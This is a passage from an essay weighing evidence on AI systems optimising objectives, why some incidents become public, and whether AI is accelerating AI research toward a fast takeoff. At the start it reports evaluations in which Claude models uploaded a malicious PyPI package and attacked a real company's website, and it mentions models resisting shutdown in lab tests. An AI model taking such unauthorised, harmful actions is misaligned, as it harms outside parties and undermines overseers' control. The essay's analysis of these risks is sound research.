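Some incidents were more aggressive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that come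 with released products. They were mistaken about where they were, like a driverless car that fails to recognise a construction zone, but they could do many more things as a result.

It is hard to say what Claude was optimising. Its training rewarded some kinds of behaviour, but that doesn't show that it had a single objective when it visited these websites. The simplest explanation is that it was trying to finish its assigned tasks and gave too little weight to the restrictions and to the people who owned the sites. Some of the workarounds may have given it access it wasn't supposed to have, and gaining such access is a modest instrumental goal. The accounts don't describe Claude trying to keep that access for later use or to avoid being switched off, as some models did in laboratory tests.

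The restrictions on the pricing programs worked differently. A program with a list of 15 prices can't charge a sixteenth, but an agent that can browse the web and write code may have dozens of ways to do the same thing. Blocking one leaves the others, so the restriction works only if the agent treats it as a reason to stop. Cutting off internet access is closer to shortening the list of prices, which may be why Anthropic chose it.

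### Which incidents become public

We can't estimate from these cases how often optimising systems cause harm, because people found them in different ways. Researchers could study German petrol stations because the law made prices public, but most markets have no public price database. Waymo has to report safety defects to a federal regulator, and a passing driver filmed the incident involving the police. Anthropic searched an enormous number of its own transcripts, and a company that didn't search would have fewer incidents to report, even if its models behaved worse.

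We can't rank pricing software, driverless cars and language models by counting news stories, because investigators may find a larger share of the incidents for some systems than for others. Suppose two systems each make a million decisions and each has ten known incidents. If investigators find every incident involving the first but only 1 per cent of those involving the second, the second has had about 1,000. Dramatic events are easier to notice than a few extra cents on a litre of petrol, and the harm from a system that successfully hid its actions wouldn't be in the record at all.

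The way these cases are selected can make AI look worse or better than it is. Journalists rarely report on a feed that shows someone a useful post or a car that stops correctly at a closure, so news coverage overrepresents failures. Companies also tend to withdraw systems that perform very badly, so the ones that stay in use for years tend to be better than the full range of what engineers have built.

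The narrow systems did not seek power, but that doesn't show what they would do if they could take more kinds of actions. A pricing program had no way to buy a server, and Twitter's ranking algorithm couldn't open a bank account. Their records would have been the same whether or not their objectives gave them a reason to seek such things.

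## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Pricing programs and driverless cars don't improve AI, so their record doesn't show how fast a takeoff would be. Engineers have used other narrow optimisers to design neural networks, lay out chips and speed up training code, usually with modest results. General models that write code and run experiments probably have a much larger effect on AI research, but public measurements of that effect conflict, and the most informative evidence is confidential.

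### Narrow optimisers that work on AI

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le trained one neural network to design others. The designer network proposed a structure for an image classifier, and its reward was the trained classifier's accuracy on new images. After 12,800 attempts on 800 graphics processors, they had a classifier with an error rate of 3.65 per cent, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier network of a similar kind. It was also 5 per cent faster. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar found that picking structures at random did at least as well as one leading search method.

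Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning to arrange the components of Google's AI chips. In less than six hours, their program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. People chose its objective, an estimate of layout quality based on wire length and crowding, and checked the results with standard design software. Researchers still dispute how much the program improved on existing methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that older methods often did better. Google's researchers replied that this test had left out an essential stage of training.

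Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a general model with a narrow objective. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Engineers write the evaluator, so they decide what counts as better. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system sped up one part of the training code for Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

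The two training figures imply that this code took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. A 1 per cent saving every week for a year would cut training time by about 41 per cent, but somebody would have to keep finding new things to optimise and writing a reliable test for each.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures general models by their time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on them. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve to its results:

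chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take people 27 hours and 80 per cent of those that take just under 7. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

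Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and a little over four months from 2023 onwards.

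METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time, for example, would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that affected only the hard tasks would change the growth rate. If METR gave those tasks to its fastest people, it would underestimate how quickly horizons are growing.

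Faster progress in AI capabilities doesn't prove that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a capability index, and the best score on it has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. AI could do little research in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with developers introducing reasoning models and putting more effort into reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

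### Code and the pace of research

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

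A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. His claim can be consistent with the October finding. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab has to increase its efforts just to keep the same pace. AI could supply that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains without making progress any faster. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to emphasise how useful the lab's AI is.

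Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that this probably makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. As a rough illustration, if code and everything else matter equally, and output grows with the square root of each, eight times as much code produces about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. Kwa says that others at METR disagree. If research needs code and experiments in fixed proportions, most of the extra code adds nothing to research output.

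Some of the code may also be poor. METR's *Notes* page summarises a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. All the changes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. It thought AI was probably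 responsible for most of the acceleration.

To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.) Suppose half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Suppose also that software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and grows with the square root of each. Tripling software progress then takes 3² = 9 times as much work from the researchers.

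Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, and raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, but this only weakly supports Cotra's estimate. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

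Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued acceleration, so outsiders can't check the most important step in METR's argument. The public evidence also fits more than one pattern. dprkay (2026) replotted the index scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found them consistent with one large jump, when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. This would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

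METR's result, if correct, is evidence against the strictest version of the view that limited computing power will hold research back, which holds that extra thinking adds almost nothing without extra chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling of pace driven mainly by AI labour rules out this version, but that shortages of computing power could still slow research later.

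### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another kind of evidence is how well models predict text before developers train them to do tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) reports this record for OpenAI's models, tested on OpenAI's own code. It uses the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each actual next token. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks.

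*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token by about 2 per cent, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17 per cent.

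The kink in the graph may reflect a delay at OpenAI more than the help of AI research assistants. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with more computing power than before. This explanation fits the timing well, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that Toby Ord thinks the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurement.

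Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own data and stressed this weakness. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
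|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index.

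The reverse happened in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but the trend in two public capability indices didn't change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

### Where the improvements come from

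Kaplan also says that better algorithms have improved AI's abilities more than extra computing power has in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. The role of algorithms matters for the feedback loop because AI can help improve algorithms much sooner than it can help build chip factories. But Kaplan describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and we can't infer from the importance of algorithms whether people or AI discovered them.

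"Algorithms" in this sense can include better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. This supports Benthall's view that a machine's access to data may matter more than its ability to redesign itself. However, the study's largest training runs used about 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than are needed to train the latest models, and some improvements only help at a large scale.

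Improvements of that kind would weaken a feedback loop limited to a fixed supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that measured the gain at the larger size would credit all of it to research, although most of it depended on having more computing power. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which is often enough to keep this distortion small, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

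### Why the measurements disagree

The length of tasks AI can complete, the share of code it writes, pretraining loss and the overall pace of research are different quantities. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 for coding and 60 for running experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days. Research is then about 1.6 times as fast, even though AI writes nearly all the code and the length of tasks it can complete may have doubled several times. If the next discovery also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the lab makes discoveries at almost the same rate as before.

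A lab in this position could truthfully report that AI writes most of its code, that AI has become essential to its progress and that progress has not sped up. It might also see a sudden drop in loss because it had started a larger training run. So Google DeepMind's steady index doesn't refute METR's findings about Anthropic. The two companies may also differ in how good their internal models are and how they use them.

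Measured growth also depends on the units used. Growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings, so a capability index rising twice as fast doesn't mean that intelligence is growing twice as fast.

### How far this is from a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff would take days or weeks, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by only about 9 per cent in two weeks. Ten doublings take three years and would raise a horizon of 27 hours to about 13 years of one person's work. To fit ten doublings into two weeks, time horizons would have to double about every 34 hours, nearly 80 times as fast as at present.

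The doublings could get shorter. If each took four fifths as long as the one before, a doubling would take 34 hours after about 18 months. But the feedback loop would have to stay as strong as in the r = 1.5 case for about 20 doublings in a row, without the delays from slow tests that Luuk modelled. Nothing that METR, Google DeepMind or OpenAI has published shows a loop that strong.

Cotra warns of a slower event that would still be very fast by ordinary standards. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way". That seems right, because we can infer little from a single doubling of pace about whether a second will follow.

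### The record of forecasts

Expert forecasts are weaker evidence than these measurements, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion and most forecasters start from the same public data. Still, their past errors have mostly been underestimates. Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had expected models to score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

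This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress on tests, but it is weak evidence about takeoff. Someone could badly underestimate mathematics scores and still be right that experiments will limit the pace of AI research.

Forecasters can also correct themselves too soon. When the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The next model reached about 12 hours within months, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess had been too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. Forecasts of the speed-up in research were less accurate. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

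Well-informed people still disagree widely about how soon AI will match or replace human researchers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after the article, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The forecasts differ partly because AI could match the best researchers long before it automates everything. But Patel and Erdil also disagree about how far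 success in mathematics will carry over to less tidy work.

### Which systems do the research

The acceleration that METR found comes mostly from broad models that people use as programmers and researchers. AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to Gemini cut training time by 1 per cent, whereas METR attributes most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes one project and the second a whole company, but narrow optimisers still seem unlikely to account for more than a small part of the difference.

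Narrow objectives have a place in this work. Broad models help researchers most on problems where a test can check the answer, as AlphaEvolve's evaluator does, and reinforcement learning has improved the models most on these problems. Each problem may be a small world with its own measure of success, but the model moves from one to another, and no single utility function covers the whole process. This is closer to the distributed improvement Drexler described than to a maximiser rewriting itself.

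People still decide which problems are worth solving, and models are much weaker at this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models become good at choosing research directions, people could stop taking part in most AI research even if no one has built a utility maximiser. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see what share of AI research AI performs. That share would track this change more directly than loss or the amount of code.
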